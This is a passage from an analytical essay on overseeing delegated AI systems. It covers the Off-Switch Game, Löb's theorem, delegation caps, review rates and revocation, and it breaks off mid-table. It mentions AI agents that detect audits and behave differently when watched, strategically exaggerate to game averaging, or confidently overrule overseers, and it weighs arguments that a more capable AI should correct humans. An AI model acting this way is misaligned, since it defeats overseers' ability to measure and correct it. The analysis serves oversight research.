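A simple model shows why confidence is a problem. Li and colleagues cite the Off-Switch Game, which asks when a robot does better by letting a human decide whether to switch it off. Suppose an action is worth +10 if it is right, −10 if it is wrong and 0 if the robot does not take it. The robot thinks the action is right with probability $p$. The human misjudges it with probability $e$, whether it is right or wrong. Acting alone has an expected value of $10p - 10(1-p)$, and deferring has an expected value of $10p(1-e) - 10(1-p)e$, which simplifies to $10(p-e)$. Deferring is better when

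$$10(p-e) > 10(2p-1), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad e < 1-p.$$

A robot that is 60% sure its action is right should defer to a human who errs less than 40% of the time, but one that is 99% sure should defer only to a human who errs less than 1% of the time. A wrongly confident robot will therefore overrule good overseers, and by its own estimate it will be right to do so.

The developer has a larger frame than any single version of a model because it can see the record of the other versions. Suppose that different versions all output 99% confidence about such actions but are wrong 5% of the time. Always deferring to the human would then do better than relying on the models' own judgment only if the human erred less than 5% of the time.

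Askell and colleagues ask Claude for less than full obedience. It may disagree, including with Anthropic, as long as it does not actively undermine people with the proper authority to check it. They prioritize oversight only for the current period of AI development, and say this priority does not mean that being overseeable matters more than being good. The summary in the online edition, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, lists mistaken beliefs, flawed values and limited understanding of context among the reasons models go wrong. More information would correct limited understanding of context, and often mistaken beliefs, but not necessarily flawed values.

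One difficulty is that a model learns to accept correction through the same imperfect training that shapes its other values. Askell and colleagues want this disposition to survive flaws in those values, but it may not.

*Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the limits on an AI system's actions must sit outside the part of the system that learns. When the researchers taught AI agents to refuse certain actions, the agents became generally more cautious instead of learning the operator's specific rule. They propose robots that can keep learning skills without limit, while a separate gate checks the effect of every action against a fixed list of permissions. Only the operator can add to the list, by signing a change that goes on a public record. The researchers built the systems they cite as evidence, and the gate can guarantee compliance with the list only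 if it classifies effects correctly.

### What logic shows about stronger theories

Mathematical logic seems to prove the whole position. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal theory strong enough for arithmetic, with rules that a machine could list, cannot prove its own consistency, which means that its rules never lead to a contradiction. A stronger theory can prove the weaker one consistent, and the simplest way to build one is to add "the old theory is consistent" as a new axiom.

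Even if a theory could prove its own consistency, the proof would not be evidence that it is consistent. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory can also prove that it is consistent. Similarly, a monitor's report that it is working properly is not evidence that it is, because a corrupted monitor could report the same thing.

The closest link to delegation comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write $\Box S$ for "the theory $T$ proves $S$". Löb showed that

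$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box S \rightarrow S), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } S.$$

A theory $T$ can therefore prove "if $T$ proves $S$, then $S$" only if it already proves the statement $S$. Gödel's result is the case where $S$ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, because "if $T$ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that $T$ is consistent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), applied Löb's theorem to an AI agent that builds its own successor. The agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and the successor must follow the same rule using the same theory. To trust the successor in general, the agent would have to prove that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this about a particular action only if it can already prove that action safe. It would therefore have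 to check every future action in advance, which defeats the purpose of delegating.

The agent can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker theory. For example, there could be a stack of 100 theories, each with extra axioms stating that whatever the theory below it proves is true. An agent that uses the top theory can approve a successor that uses the next one down, and so on. Approval always passes from a stronger theory to a weaker one, as the larger-frame view requires, but the stack eventually runs out. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) discusses the harder problem of an agent that must trust a successor more capable than itself, whose actions it cannot predict. Because successors should be improving, a stack of ever weaker theories suits them poorly.

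The stronger theory is also no more certain than the weaker one. It contains all the weaker theory's axioms, so any contradiction in the weaker theory is also in the stronger. Anyone who doubts that the weaker theory is consistent has at least as much reason to doubt the stronger one, so a consistency proof from the stronger theory will not reassure them. By analogy, approval from a higher layer is worth only as much as the independent reasons for trusting that layer.

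A theory can also prove another theory consistent without containing it. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of standard arithmetic with methods that were weaker than arithmetic in most respects but stronger in one, a principle of induction along an infinite ordering. Neither system contains the other. The certifying system must have something the other lacks, but this makes it more like an independent check, such as the second thermometer, than a higher level in a chain of command.

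In 1939 Alan Turing studied what he called ordinal logics, in which one keeps adding consistency axioms past any finite number of steps. If one chooses the steps well, every true statement that a checkable property holds for all whole numbers becomes provable at some stage. Solomon Feferman later used a stronger principle to extend this result to every truth of arithmetic. Beyond the finite stages, the steps need labels called ordinal notations, and no mechanical test can always tell a valid notation from an invalid one. Turing called the ability to recognise a valid notation "intuition" and the ability needed to follow the rules "ingenuity".

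Li and colleagues compare this with oversight. They argue that a machine can apply rules, but some judgments need an input that the rules and the record do not supply. The comparison is useful because it shows that no final theory certifies all the others. However, people may not be able to supply that input, since nobody has shown that they can always recognise valid notations either. Turing's construction also tailors the notation to the statement, so recognising that the notation is valid is as hard as knowing that the statement is true.

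All these theorems concern proof. Gödel's theorem does not prevent a model from gathering evidence about its own reliability by sampling its behaviour. The logical argument is therefore strongest against designs that require a proof of safety before every delegation, and few AI systems in use work that way.

### Three senses of "larger"

A layer can have a larger frame because it has more information, is more capable, or has more legitimate authority. Suppose a developer sells hospitals an AI model that calculates drug doses, and a public regulator sets the maximum error rate.

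| Layer | Information the others lack | Ability to assess a dosing method | Legitimate authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Incident reports from competing products | Lowest | Sets the error limit by law |
| Developer | Customers' complaints and results from earlier versions | Moderate, with testing tools | Sets the product's goals within the law |
| Model | Every calculation as it runs | Highest | Only what the developer delegates |

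The model calculates that removing a second safety check would deliver treatment sooner and save more patients than the extra errors would harm. If the change would breach the error limit, it needs the regulator's approval, even if the calculation is right and the regulator can't follow it. The regulator's authority doesn't help it find a mistake in the calculation, but a competitor's incident report might. Each layer has a larger frame than the others in some respect.

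A similar split arose in a court case, where a company had the information and the court had the authority. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) discusses COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The company kept its method secret, and in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide whether judges could use the scores without being able to inspect how the program produced them. The court allowed it, but required written warnings and barred judges from treating a score as decisive. The program had no great advantage in capability, since it predicted reoffending about as well as untrained volunteers did.

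Disclosure would have removed most of that difficulty. Rost compares six governance arrangements and finds that disclosure helps less as AI systems become more capable relative to their overseers. Some recent models can tell when someone is testing them and behave differently, and access to a model's internal numbers alone does not reveal this. More information enlarges a layer's frame only if the layer can interpret it. Rost was the only person who rated the arrangements. Those for the most capable models also tended to have the weakest institutions, so the comparison cannot show whether disclosure helped less because the models were more capable or because the institutions were weaker.

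The phrase "larger frame" hides these differences. A layer's need for outside information does not by itself justify an upper layer's control of the goals, because "larger" refers to information in the first case and authority in the second. Getting from one to the other requires the premise that the upper layer has standing to set the goals.

### If capability decides who corrects whom

If "larger" means "more capable", the argument supports human control only as long as people see more than AI systems do. An AI system that understood law, medicine and its own workings better than any regulator would have the largest frame. By this argument, people would then be the lower layer, unable to see how their own goals had drifted, and the AI ought to correct them.

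*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines such an arrangement in its most favourable form. An AI system far more capable than any human institution has authority over a limited field, people can override it, and its mandate lapses unless they renew it. Rost also assumes that the system sincerely tries to do its job. Even so, it fails four of the paper's six conditions for acceptable authority. Citizens cannot assess its reasons, they cannot effectively contest its power, its remit tends to grow, and its failure would be catastrophic because so much depends on it.

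In its simplest form, the reply from standing is that knowing more doesn't entitle anyone to rule, however capable they are. The philosopher David Estlund calls the step from "you know better" to "you may rule" the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know far more about a patient's illness than the patient does, but this doesn't entitle the doctor to operate without consent.

Joseph Raz's account of authority is more favourable to the AI. Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They need not understand its reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record. Rost thinks this is the most promising defence of AI authority and explains why it becomes harder to apply as the capability gap widens. People need a measure of success to judge the record, and they need to know whether that measure captures what they care about before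 they can trust it. A sufficiently capable AI might be the only party able to tell, and it could also influence the measure.

Other replies are less secure. Robert Dahl argued against rule by wise guardians partly because no group of people has the knowledge and virtue the job demands. An AI system might have the knowledge, so that part of his argument could stop holding. Philip Pettit defines domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in others' lives, whether or not anyone uses it. A benevolent AI that people could not effectively override would still dominate them, even if they had the right to override it on paper.

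Rost considers the objection that these tests come from democratic theory and so rule out a superhuman ruler from the start. He replies that the same framework produces mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks, for instance, largely pass on accountability. This shows that the framework can distinguish between institutions, but it does not fully answer the objection, since all those institutions consist of people whom other people can understand. In a more candid second reply, Rost accepts that the framework depends on a rough equality of understanding between rulers and ruled, and says that this assumption now has to be defended openly.

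One weakness of the reply from standing is that those who have standing can give it away. Rost describes how legislatures that see an AI perform well in one field might lawfully hand it another, then more. In a crisis, the AI might act outside its mandate and win approval afterwards, and the vague boundaries between fields make it easier for its role to expand. Each step might be reasonable and properly authorised, yet together they could leave the people who formally have the right to set goals deciding very little.

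The second weakness is that having the standing to decide doesn't ensure that people can decide well. If people cannot assess a very capable AI that governs them, they will also struggle to assess one they are supposed to govern. Li and colleagues accept that people who sign off on decisions need evidence, time and the power to intervene, and that without these they mainly serve to take the blame.

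The sources also disagree about who has standing. Li and colleagues leave it to society to judge whether the standard is legitimate. Anthropic's document gives the company a large part in correcting Claude, but the Oversight Board's *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* objects that the document includes little about how anyone would hold Anthropic to account. The Oversight Board reviews content decisions by the social media company Meta, so it has experience of a company that writes its own rules. Sawaf goes further and would not let the developer act as judge at all, because it profits from the system. On that view, being one layer above the model is not enough, and the authority to set limits has to come from a body that the developer does not control.

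## The case for delegation with oversight

Advocates of bounded delegation would treat AI systems much as a bank treats a branch manager. The bank lets the manager approve loans up to a fixed amount, reads a sample of the files every month and can withdraw the manager's authority at any time, but it doesn't ask for proof that the manager's judgment is still sound. Advocates can accept that a layer can't certify its own goals, and claim only that limits, sampling and the power to revoke authority make delegation safe enough.

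"Safe enough" is a claim about quantities, so its defenders have to say how tight the limits should be, how much work to sample, and how long a system may run before somebody checks it. Economists studied how to set such limits long before anyone delegated decisions to AI.

### When delegating beats deciding centrally

The economist Bengt Holmström posed the problem in the 1970s and set it out in *On The Theory of Delegation*. A *principal* delegates to an agent who knows more about the situation but wants something slightly different. In the standard version, the principal cannot pay for good decisions and can only choose which decisions to permit. The theory therefore fits AI systems fairly well, since they do not work for pay.

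Suppose a developer lets an AI agent choose each day how many servers to run. The right number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the agent can see the demand data that reveal it. The agent always chooses too many by the same amount. Measured in hundreds of servers, the right number $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses $\theta + b$, where $b$ is its bias. The developer's loss is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

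A developer who knows nothing about demand does best to run 50 servers every day, at an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. If the agent decides freely, the loss is $b^2$, so free delegation is better when $b$ is below $\sqrt{1/12}$, about 0.29. An agent that orders 10 servers too many ($b = 0.1$) causes a loss of only 0.01, roughly an eighth of the loss when the developer decides without it.

The developer could instead ask the agent for its estimate and then decide. But an agent that knows how the developer will use its answer has a reason to exaggerate. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this problem in 1982. By their method, an agent with a bias of 0.1 can credibly convey only whether the right number is above or below 30. The developer's loss is then about 0.031, or about three times the loss from free delegation. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the developer learns nothing from the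 agent's answers.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a principal does better to delegate a decision than to ask the agent for information and then decide, unless their conflict of interest is large compared with the principal's uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. The veto result is less settled. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) cites a 2007 paper by Marino in which keeping a veto is better for the principal, under different assumptions about preferences and about which situations are likely.

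All these comparisons assume that the agent shades its answers strategically. If an AI agent reported its preferred number, the developer could subtract the known bias and lose nothing. Someone who wants a human to approve every AI decision can reject Dessein's conclusion only by claiming to know that the agent does not anticipate how its reviewers will respond.

### A cap under unseen drift

Delegation need not be all or nothing. Holmström proved, as Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, recount, that in this example the principal should let the agent choose anything within an interval. For an agent that aims too high, what matters is the upper end, a cap. With a cap of $c$, the average loss is

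$$b^2(c-b) + \frac{b^3 + (1-c)^3}{3},$$

which is smallest at $c = 1 - b$. The best cap for a bias of 0.1 is therefore 0.9, or 90 servers. The agent hits it only when the right number is above 80. In those cases the right number averages 90, which is exactly what the cap allows.

This improves the developer's loss only slightly, from 0.010 to 0.009. The cap matters more if the bias later grows and nobody notices.

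| Agent's bias | Developer always runs 50 | No cap | Cap stays at 90 | Developer detects the bias and responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.142 | 0.083 |
| 0.9 | 0.083 | 0.810 | 0.243 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.3, free delegation is worse than running 50 servers every day, but the outdated cap keeps the average loss to 0.063. On days when the right number is below 60, the agent orders 30 too many, which adds 0.054 to the average. On days when it is above 60, the cap limits the order to 90, and the loss adds only 0.009. The outdated cap keeps delegation worthwhile until the bias reaches about 0.35, compared with 0.29 without a cap.

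The last column shows what detection would add. A developer who detected a bias of 0.3 would lower the cap to 70, reducing the loss from 0.063 to 0.054. At a bias of 0.5, the best cap is 50, which leaves the agent nothing useful to decide, and beyond that the developer should withdraw the agent's authority. Limits provide most of the protection while drift is moderate, but sampling and revocation become essential when it is large.

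The example favors the cap in one respect, because the drift goes in the direction the developer expected. If the agent began to order 30 servers too few, it would never reach the cap, and the loss would be 0.09. A minimum of 10 servers would reduce the loss to 0.063, but someone would have to think of it beforehand. The minimum would add no loss while the original bias lasts, because an agent that orders 10 too many never orders fewer than 10.

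Limits are also much weaker against an agent that knows the right answer and works against it. The range that suits a slightly biased agent is 10 to 90 servers. If a hostile agent always chose the worse end of that range, the average loss would be about 0.44, more than five times the loss from deciding centrally.

A different kind of limit works even if the principal doesn't know the agent's bias. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) considers an agent that makes two decisions and is biased the same way on both. When the bias is large, the principal does best by fixing the sum of the two decisions and letting the agent choose the difference. In the example, the developer would give two services a total of 100 servers, and the agent would divide them. The agent wants more for both, so the two biases cancel. The loss is about 0.042 per service, half the loss from central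 decisions, and it stays the same whether the agent wants 10 extra servers for each service or 300.

With this protection, the developer loses more than the 0.009 it would have lost under a cap suited to a known bias of 0.1. A shared budget also does not contain drift that affects one service more than the other. If the biases are 0.3 and 0.1, the difference adds 0.01 to the loss on each service.

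### What the economic model leaves out

Later work relaxed some of Holmström's assumptions. According to Ball and Gao, Melumad and Shibano showed in 1991 that an interval remains the best rule when the bias varies with the situation, provided it does not vary too much. When it varies a lot, the principal should offer just two options. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) showed that an interval is best whenever the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007) studied a long-lived principal who deals with a series of short-lived agents, much as a company replaces one version of a model with the next. It found that when the bias is small, a cap is best under almost every distribution of situations.

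The agent in these models usually knows the right answer, but Ball and Gao let it decide how much to investigate, which changes the best limits. The principal may then want to forbid the choice the agent would make without investigating, leaving a gap in the middle of the permitted range, because an agent without that option has more reason to investigate. For some levels of effort that investigation requires, the principal prefers an agent with a small bias to one with none. Limits on an AI agent could similarly affect how much it checks before acting, though whether AI systems respond to effort as the model assumes is an open question.

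For governance, the more serious omission is that the example represents drift as a single number. A system's goal can change in kind, as when a coding agent starts to optimise for passing tests instead of for working software. Squared error also assumes that the developer can average each mistake with the others. It is of little use for a mistake like deleting a database, where limiting the one irreversible action matters more than keeping the average error low.

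### How far apart to place the checks

A cap needs no information about the agent once someone has set it, but sampling raises the question of timing. Li and colleagues divide a long task into units, such as one cycle in which a coding agent edits, tests and retries. Suppose each unit is correct with probability at least $p$, given that all the earlier ones were. A run of $L$ units is then entirely correct with probability at least $p^L$. If the designer wants that probability to be at least $\tau$ before anyone checks, the longest permissible run is

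$$L^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln p} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down.

With a unit reliability of 0.95 and a target of 0.5, the formula gives an interval of 13 units. The probability that all 13 are correct is 0.513, and a fourteenth unit would lower it to 0.488. Raising the reliability to 0.99 extends the interval to 68 units, so cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% allows checks to be about five times as far apart.

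The target of 0.5 allows nearly half of segments to reach the checkpoint with an error, so it makes sense only if the checkpoint is good at finding errors. For a target of 0.9 with the same agent, someone would have to check the work every two units.

The total risk therefore depends heavily on how reliably the overseer corrects errors. Let $q$ be the probability that the overseer detects and corrects a faulty segment. Each segment then leaves its checkpoint correct with probability at least $p^L + (1 - p^L)q$. The product of these probabilities over all checkpoints is a lower bound on the chance that no error gets through, which gives an upper bound on the total risk. The table applies this to an agent with unit reliability $p = 0.95$ and a check every $L = 13$ units. Li and colleagues calculate the case of 100 units with an overseer who corrects 99% of faulty segments, and the other entries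 come from the same formula.

| Faulty segments the overseer corrects | Maximum risk over 100 units | Maximum risk over 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 18% | 85% |
| 90% | 33% | 98% |
| 50% | 89% | Nearly 100% |

Even if an overseer corrects nine in ten faulty segments, the chance of at least one uncorrected error over eight checkpoints could be as high as a third. No overseer with a fixed error rate can keep this maximum low over an indefinitely long task. The true risk may be lower, since the agent may be more reliable than guaranteed and may repair earlier mistakes.

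These formulas don't prove that frequent checks are better than a single check at the end. With the same agent and the best overseer in the table, one final check of the whole 100-unit task gives a maximum risk of about 1%, lower than the 3.8% for eight checks. Li and colleagues warn against ranking the two schedules this way, because the 3.8% counts every checkpoint that let an error through, even if the agent later recovered, while the 1% counts only errors that remain at the end. The comparison also assumes that the overseer can repair 100 units of tangled work as reliably as 13. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which earlier mistakes made later ones more likely in some models. A check at the end also comes too late for anything irreversible, so they require a check before each serious irreversible action, however the other checks are spaced.

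The formula also assumes that an overseer never spoils correct work. How well people and AI models perform as overseers has to be measured, and a designer cannot infer $q$ from the agent's reliability.

### How much to review

Organisations that process many separate outputs have to decide what share of them to review. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, derives the minimum share from three numbers: the agent's success rate before correction, $\sigma$, the share of errors that a reviewer catches, $c$, and the required success rate after correction, $p_{\min}$. If reviewers look at a share $r$ of the outputs, the success rate after correction is $\sigma + (1-\sigma)cr$. The target therefore requires

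$$r \geq \frac{p_{\min} - \sigma}{(1-\sigma)\,c}.$$

In Azevedo's example, the agent is right 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of errors, and the organisation wants 80% of delivered outputs to be correct. To reach that target, reviewers must check 0.25 ÷ 0.2925, or about 85%, of the agent's outputs.

Having to review 85% of the work removes most of the saving expected from delegation. With an agent that is right 70% of the time, reviewing about half would be enough. If drift lowers the agent's success rate from 55% to 50%, reviewers must check 92% of outputs. Below about 43%, they cannot meet the target even by checking everything, because they miss 35% of the errors. Azevedo's rule for such cases is not to delegate under the current design. The organisation needs a better agent, better reviewers or smaller tasks.

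Azevedo also estimates how long a system can run before a person needs to intervene. The calculation starts from the best quality that the system can achieve with its reviewers, then subtracts the required quality and an allowance for the complexity of the workflow. What remains is a buffer, and dividing it by the speed at which quality declines gives the time until the buffer runs out. In a reconstructed software workflow, the best achievable quality was 0.86, the target 0.75, the allowance for complexity 0.046 and the rate of decline 0.012 per time unit:

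$$\frac{0.86 - 0.75 - 0.046}{0.012} \approx 5.3 \text{ time units}.$$

This figure is an average. Quality fluctuates as it declines, and under Azevedo's assumptions more than half of all runs would fall below the target before the average time, so a cautious supervisor would step in earlier. In Azevedo's simulations, doubling the drift halved the time, as the formula predicts, but the formula overestimated the times themselves by about 20%.

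Azevedo tested the method only in simulations and a reconstruction. The simulator uses the same assumptions as the formulas, so agreement between them is better evidence for the derivation than for how real systems behave. The reviewers' catch rate stays constant, every output is either right or wrong, and the agents do not adapt to being reviewed. Azevedo acknowledges these limits. He also did not compare the method with strong alternatives, such as the techniques software testers already use to decide where to look.

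### How correction hides a weakening agent

Review can make an agent look better than it is, which Azevedo calls *masking*. In his worked example, an agent's recorded success rate before correction is 0.667. Reviewers catch 70% of its errors, which raises the delivered quality to 0.90. Anyone who sees only the delivered quality would overrate the agent by 35% and might give it more authority than its own performance justifies.

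Part of that gap comes from how Azevedo's record is calculated. The agent in the example is right 80% of the time, but the record shows 0.667 because it discounts old evidence and drifts towards zero when new evidence is scarce. If it drifted towards one half instead, it would show 0.75. The gap between the agent's true rate and the quality after correction is smaller, 0.80 against 0.94.

Masking still matters when the agent gets worse. Suppose its true success rate falls from 0.80 to 0.60, doubling its error rate. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, delivered quality falls only from 0.94 to 0.88. If they notice the extra errors, work harder and catch 85%, delivered quality stays at 0.94.

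Azevedo proposes recording each output before and after correction and basing the agent's authority only on the pre-correction record. In his simulations, a policy that relied on corrected quality alone gave agents 36% too much authority. Masking also grew along chains in which each agent worked from the corrected output of the previous one. He therefore recommends correcting problems near the start of a workflow instead of concentrating reviewers at the end.

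Under this proposal, an overseer who corrects errors well may prevent those further up from seeing them. A board that sees only the quality of finished work may conclude that its models are improving when they are getting worse and its reviewers are compensating. An earlier record of the models' uncorrected work gives the board an outside reference, but only if someone knows which of those outputs were right.

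### Delegating only what someone can verify

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes a stricter rule, under which a system may delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If part of the task is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the system should divide it further. The paper calls this contract-first decomposition, because the parties agree on how to verify completion before the work begins. *DelegateEval* (2026) applies the idea to platforms that supply personal AI agents, and gives automated tests and formal proofs as examples of suitable checks.

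Under this rule, a developer does not need to know whether a sub-agent still has the right goal if a test can establish that its output is correct. The DeepMind framework assigns any part of the task that requires human judgment to a person.

The Decoder's *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork* also describes the framework's recommended response to a failed check, a cycle in which the system assesses whether an action is reversible and how urgent the problem is. For irreversible actions, it stops the task at once or calls in a person. The researchers also suggest occasionally giving people tasks that an AI could do, so that they keep the skills they need to intervene. By their assessment, none of the protocols that AI agents currently use to exchange tasks and data fully meets the framework's requirements. One protocol can only grant or refuse access, without finer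 levels of permission, and another has no cryptographic means of verifying results.

The framework remains a design. Azevedo observes that it contains no formal bounds or theorems. Its central rule also has a gap, as the coding example showed. Each piece of that job could be verified, but nobody had checked that the pieces together met the original request for speed with no loss of accuracy. Li and colleagues similarly argue that accidents in systems with several agents can arise from the way components interact even if each works as designed, so checking every component cannot replace checking the whole.

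*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) offers a partial solution when a language model writes a robot's control software. Engineers state what the whole robot must do and what its fixed parts guarantee. Deterministic code then calculates formulas for what the remaining part, the controller, must do for the robot to meet its requirement. The language model receives these formulas as its specification, and an evaluator later scores the controller against them. If the controller violates one, the evaluator identifies which condition failed first and which part was responsible.

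The coding agent's instructions to the sub-agent would have included the accuracy condition if a program had derived them in this way. But the method works only for requirements that someone can write as a formula, so "no loss of accuracy" would have to become a particular measure on particular data. No later check would catch a mistake in that translation.

Advocates of delegation disagree about how strict to be. Taken literally, the DeepMind rule excludes content moderation and much medical screening, where reviewers can only sample decisions and will dispute some of them. Li and colleagues would allow such work under statistical audits, and Azevedo's formulas assume imperfect review. The looser position covers far more of what organisations want to delegate, but it requires them to state an error rate they will accept.

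### Taking authority back

Revoking an AI agent's authority only has an effect if several things work. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes ending an agent's authority to act for someone from shutting the agent down. Different parties may hold the two powers, for example when a customer grants the authority and a vendor runs the software. If the customer revokes the authority and the system keeps acting, the customer has to rely on the vendor to stop it. Ferreira's account is theoretical and reports no experiments.

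Revocation also has to reach every system the agent passed its authority to. The Decentralized Identity Foundation recommends enforcing limits at each transfer, so that no agent can pass on more authority than it holds. It advises against banning transfers, because agents and their users would then share credentials and get broader access than they need. A message that revokes authority can arrive just after the action it was meant to prevent, so the system that controls access should check the permission's current state before each action and, in most cases, refuse the action if it can't.

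Delay uses up some of the time Azevedo's formula allows. In his software workflow, the buffer lasts about 5.3 time units. If it takes two units to recognise a problem and withdraw the agent's authority everywhere, the organisation has to decide within about 3.3 units.

Withdrawing authority gradually is less disruptive than withdrawing it all at once. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) treats an AI system's authority as a weight between 0 and 1. The organisation acts on a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and that of an independently validated process, and shifts the weight as evidence about the AI accumulates. The weight depends mainly on external validation and assessed risk, not on the AI's reported confidence. This answers the earlier worry about confidently wrong models.

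Dixon compared this policy with five simpler ones in synthetic tests, and also replayed historical market data. The policy did best when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that moved quickly towards the validated process did better. An adaptive policy takes time to detect that an AI is poor, and its results suffer in the meantime.

In the server example with a bias of 0.3, a plain average of the agent's number and the developer's 50 gives a loss of about 0.043, compared with 0.054 for the best cap. However, an agent that learned about the averaging could exaggerate until the average equaled the number it wanted, which would return the loss to 0.09. Exaggeration has no effect on a cap. Weighting therefore suits a system that makes honest errors, but hard limits are safer if the system might be strategic.

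The Decentralized Identity Foundation also warns that if a system asks for approval at every step, whatever the stakes, its users will grant it broad permission to make the requests stop. Too much checking can therefore reduce oversight, which is another reason to concentrate checks where errors would do serious harm.

### Who measures the measurements

Every calculation so far requires someone to estimate the agent's bias, the reliability of a unit of work, the overseer's correction rate or the speed of drift. Whoever makes the estimate is another layer, with its own frame and errors. Defenders of the larger-frame view can fairly say that bounded delegation has only moved the problem to that layer.

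Li and colleagues accept that the reliability of the agent and the overseer can be validated only in each deployment. Azevedo notes that nobody observes a reviewer's catch rate directly, because missed errors leave no entry in the log. Estimates rely on the errors reviewers did examine, which may not be typical, and the reviewers' standards may drift.

A tester can get round this by planting known errors and counting how many the overseer corrects, but a good estimate takes many planted errors. To show with 95% confidence that an overseer corrects at least 99% of errors, the tester must plant 299 and see every one corrected. If the tester plants only 100 and the overseer corrects 90, the true rate could plausibly be between about 82% and 95%. For the 100-unit task above, the maximum risk would then be between 18% and 52%.

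Advocates of delegation reply that the case against delegating depends on the same unchecked quantities as the case for it. In the server example, a developer who keeps the decision does better than one who delegates freely only if the agent's bias exceeds 0.29, so the developer would have to measure the bias to know which choice is better.

The measurements also do not have to come from a layer that sees more overall. A tester who plants an error in a program knows where it is, even if the agent understands the rest of the program far better. As with the second thermometer, the tester needs one piece of information that the agent cannot alter. The measurements can also be rough. A cap chosen for a bias of 0.1 was still useful when the bias had tripled, and a shared budget worked without any estimate of the common bias.

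*Random Cap* (2026) goes further by looking for delegation rules with a guaranteed result under adverse assumptions about information. It finds that the principal should draw the cap at random from a calculated distribution. The paper presents this result as a benchmark, not a universal rule. The guarantee still relies on squared-error losses and a bias that is the same in every situation, and it could fail if the bias varied.

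The regress can therefore stop when the people responsible for a system are willing to accept the remaining uncertainty. If they are not, under the DeepMind rule they should keep the task or divide it differently. This is a reasonable answer for accidental errors.

The case for delegation with oversight is much less secure if the agent behaves differently when someone is measuring it. Audits can support a figure for $p$ only if the audited work resembles the rest, and planted errors measure an overseer's performance only on the kinds of error the tester thought to plant. An agent that recognised an audit could perform well in the sample and drift everywhere else, and a larger sample would then only make the testers more confident in the wrong figure. Azevedo's simulations cannot address this problem because his agents never adapt to review.

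## The case that upper layers see too little and drift too

A bank's head office can compare the loan files of fifty branches, which no branch manager can do. But a manager may know that the town's largest employer is about to close, months before any file shows a missed repayment. Their frames differ, and it is hard to say which is larger. Some writers conclude from cases like this that authority should often rest with lower layers, which are closer to the facts. They add that upper layers also drift, and that nobody is above the highest one to notice.

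The position draws on Friedrich Hayek's work on knowledge, Ross Ashby's on regulation, the principle of subsidiarity, and Elinor Ostrom's studies of overlapping authorities. Hardly any of this work concerns AI, so most of its lessons for AI oversight are inferences.

### Facts that head office cannot collect

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central economic planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He accepted that a committee of experts could gather scientific knowledge. His concern was knowledge of particular times and places, such as a shipper's knowledge of which cargo steamers are half-empty and could be filled. This knowledge goes out of date quickly, and it is lost in statistics, which lump together items that differ in ways that matter for the decision. A planner therefore can't obtain it by demanding better reports.

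Hayek thought the person on the spot also knew too little, because each decision has to fit with what everyone else is doing. In a market, prices help with this. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and people who use tin economise without needing to know why.

For AI oversight, this suggests leaving a decision with the layer that has the short-lived facts and sending it a brief signal about what the other layers need. The sub-agent described earlier deleted a validation step because nobody had told it about accuracy. If its instructions had set a penalty for each lost point of accuracy, it could have weighed that penalty against the time saved. But the developer would have to choose the penalty, whereas a market price reflects the bids of many people who each know something different. If the developer set it badly because they had overlooked something, every agent would inherit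 the mistake.

Hayek's argument is also weaker for AI agents than for shippers because a developer can log everything an agent reads and does, and a monitoring model can go through all of it. No planner in 1945 could have done that with an economy. Most of what the logs leave out is the user's situation, which the agent may not know either. Hayek was also writing about knowledge, not loyalty, and an agent whose goal has drifted can use local facts very effectively to pursue the wrong goal.

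### Fewer responses than disturbances

Ashby, a British psychiatrist and cyberneticist, put a numerical limit on what a regulator can do. His *law of requisite variety*, set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), applies when different disturbances produce different outcomes under the same response. Each outcome can then occur at most once for each available response, so

$$\text{number of different outcomes} \geq \frac{\text{number of disturbances}}{\text{number of responses}}.$$

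Suppose a service needs 0 to 5 extra servers on a given day, and its supervisor can add either none or three. With only two responses to six possible needs, the supervisor can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below three. Even if it adds three whenever at least three are needed, the service can still be up to two servers short. An agent close to the service that can add 0, 1 or 2 more can make up the difference.

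| Extra servers needed | Supervisor adds | Shortfall | Agent then adds | Final shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
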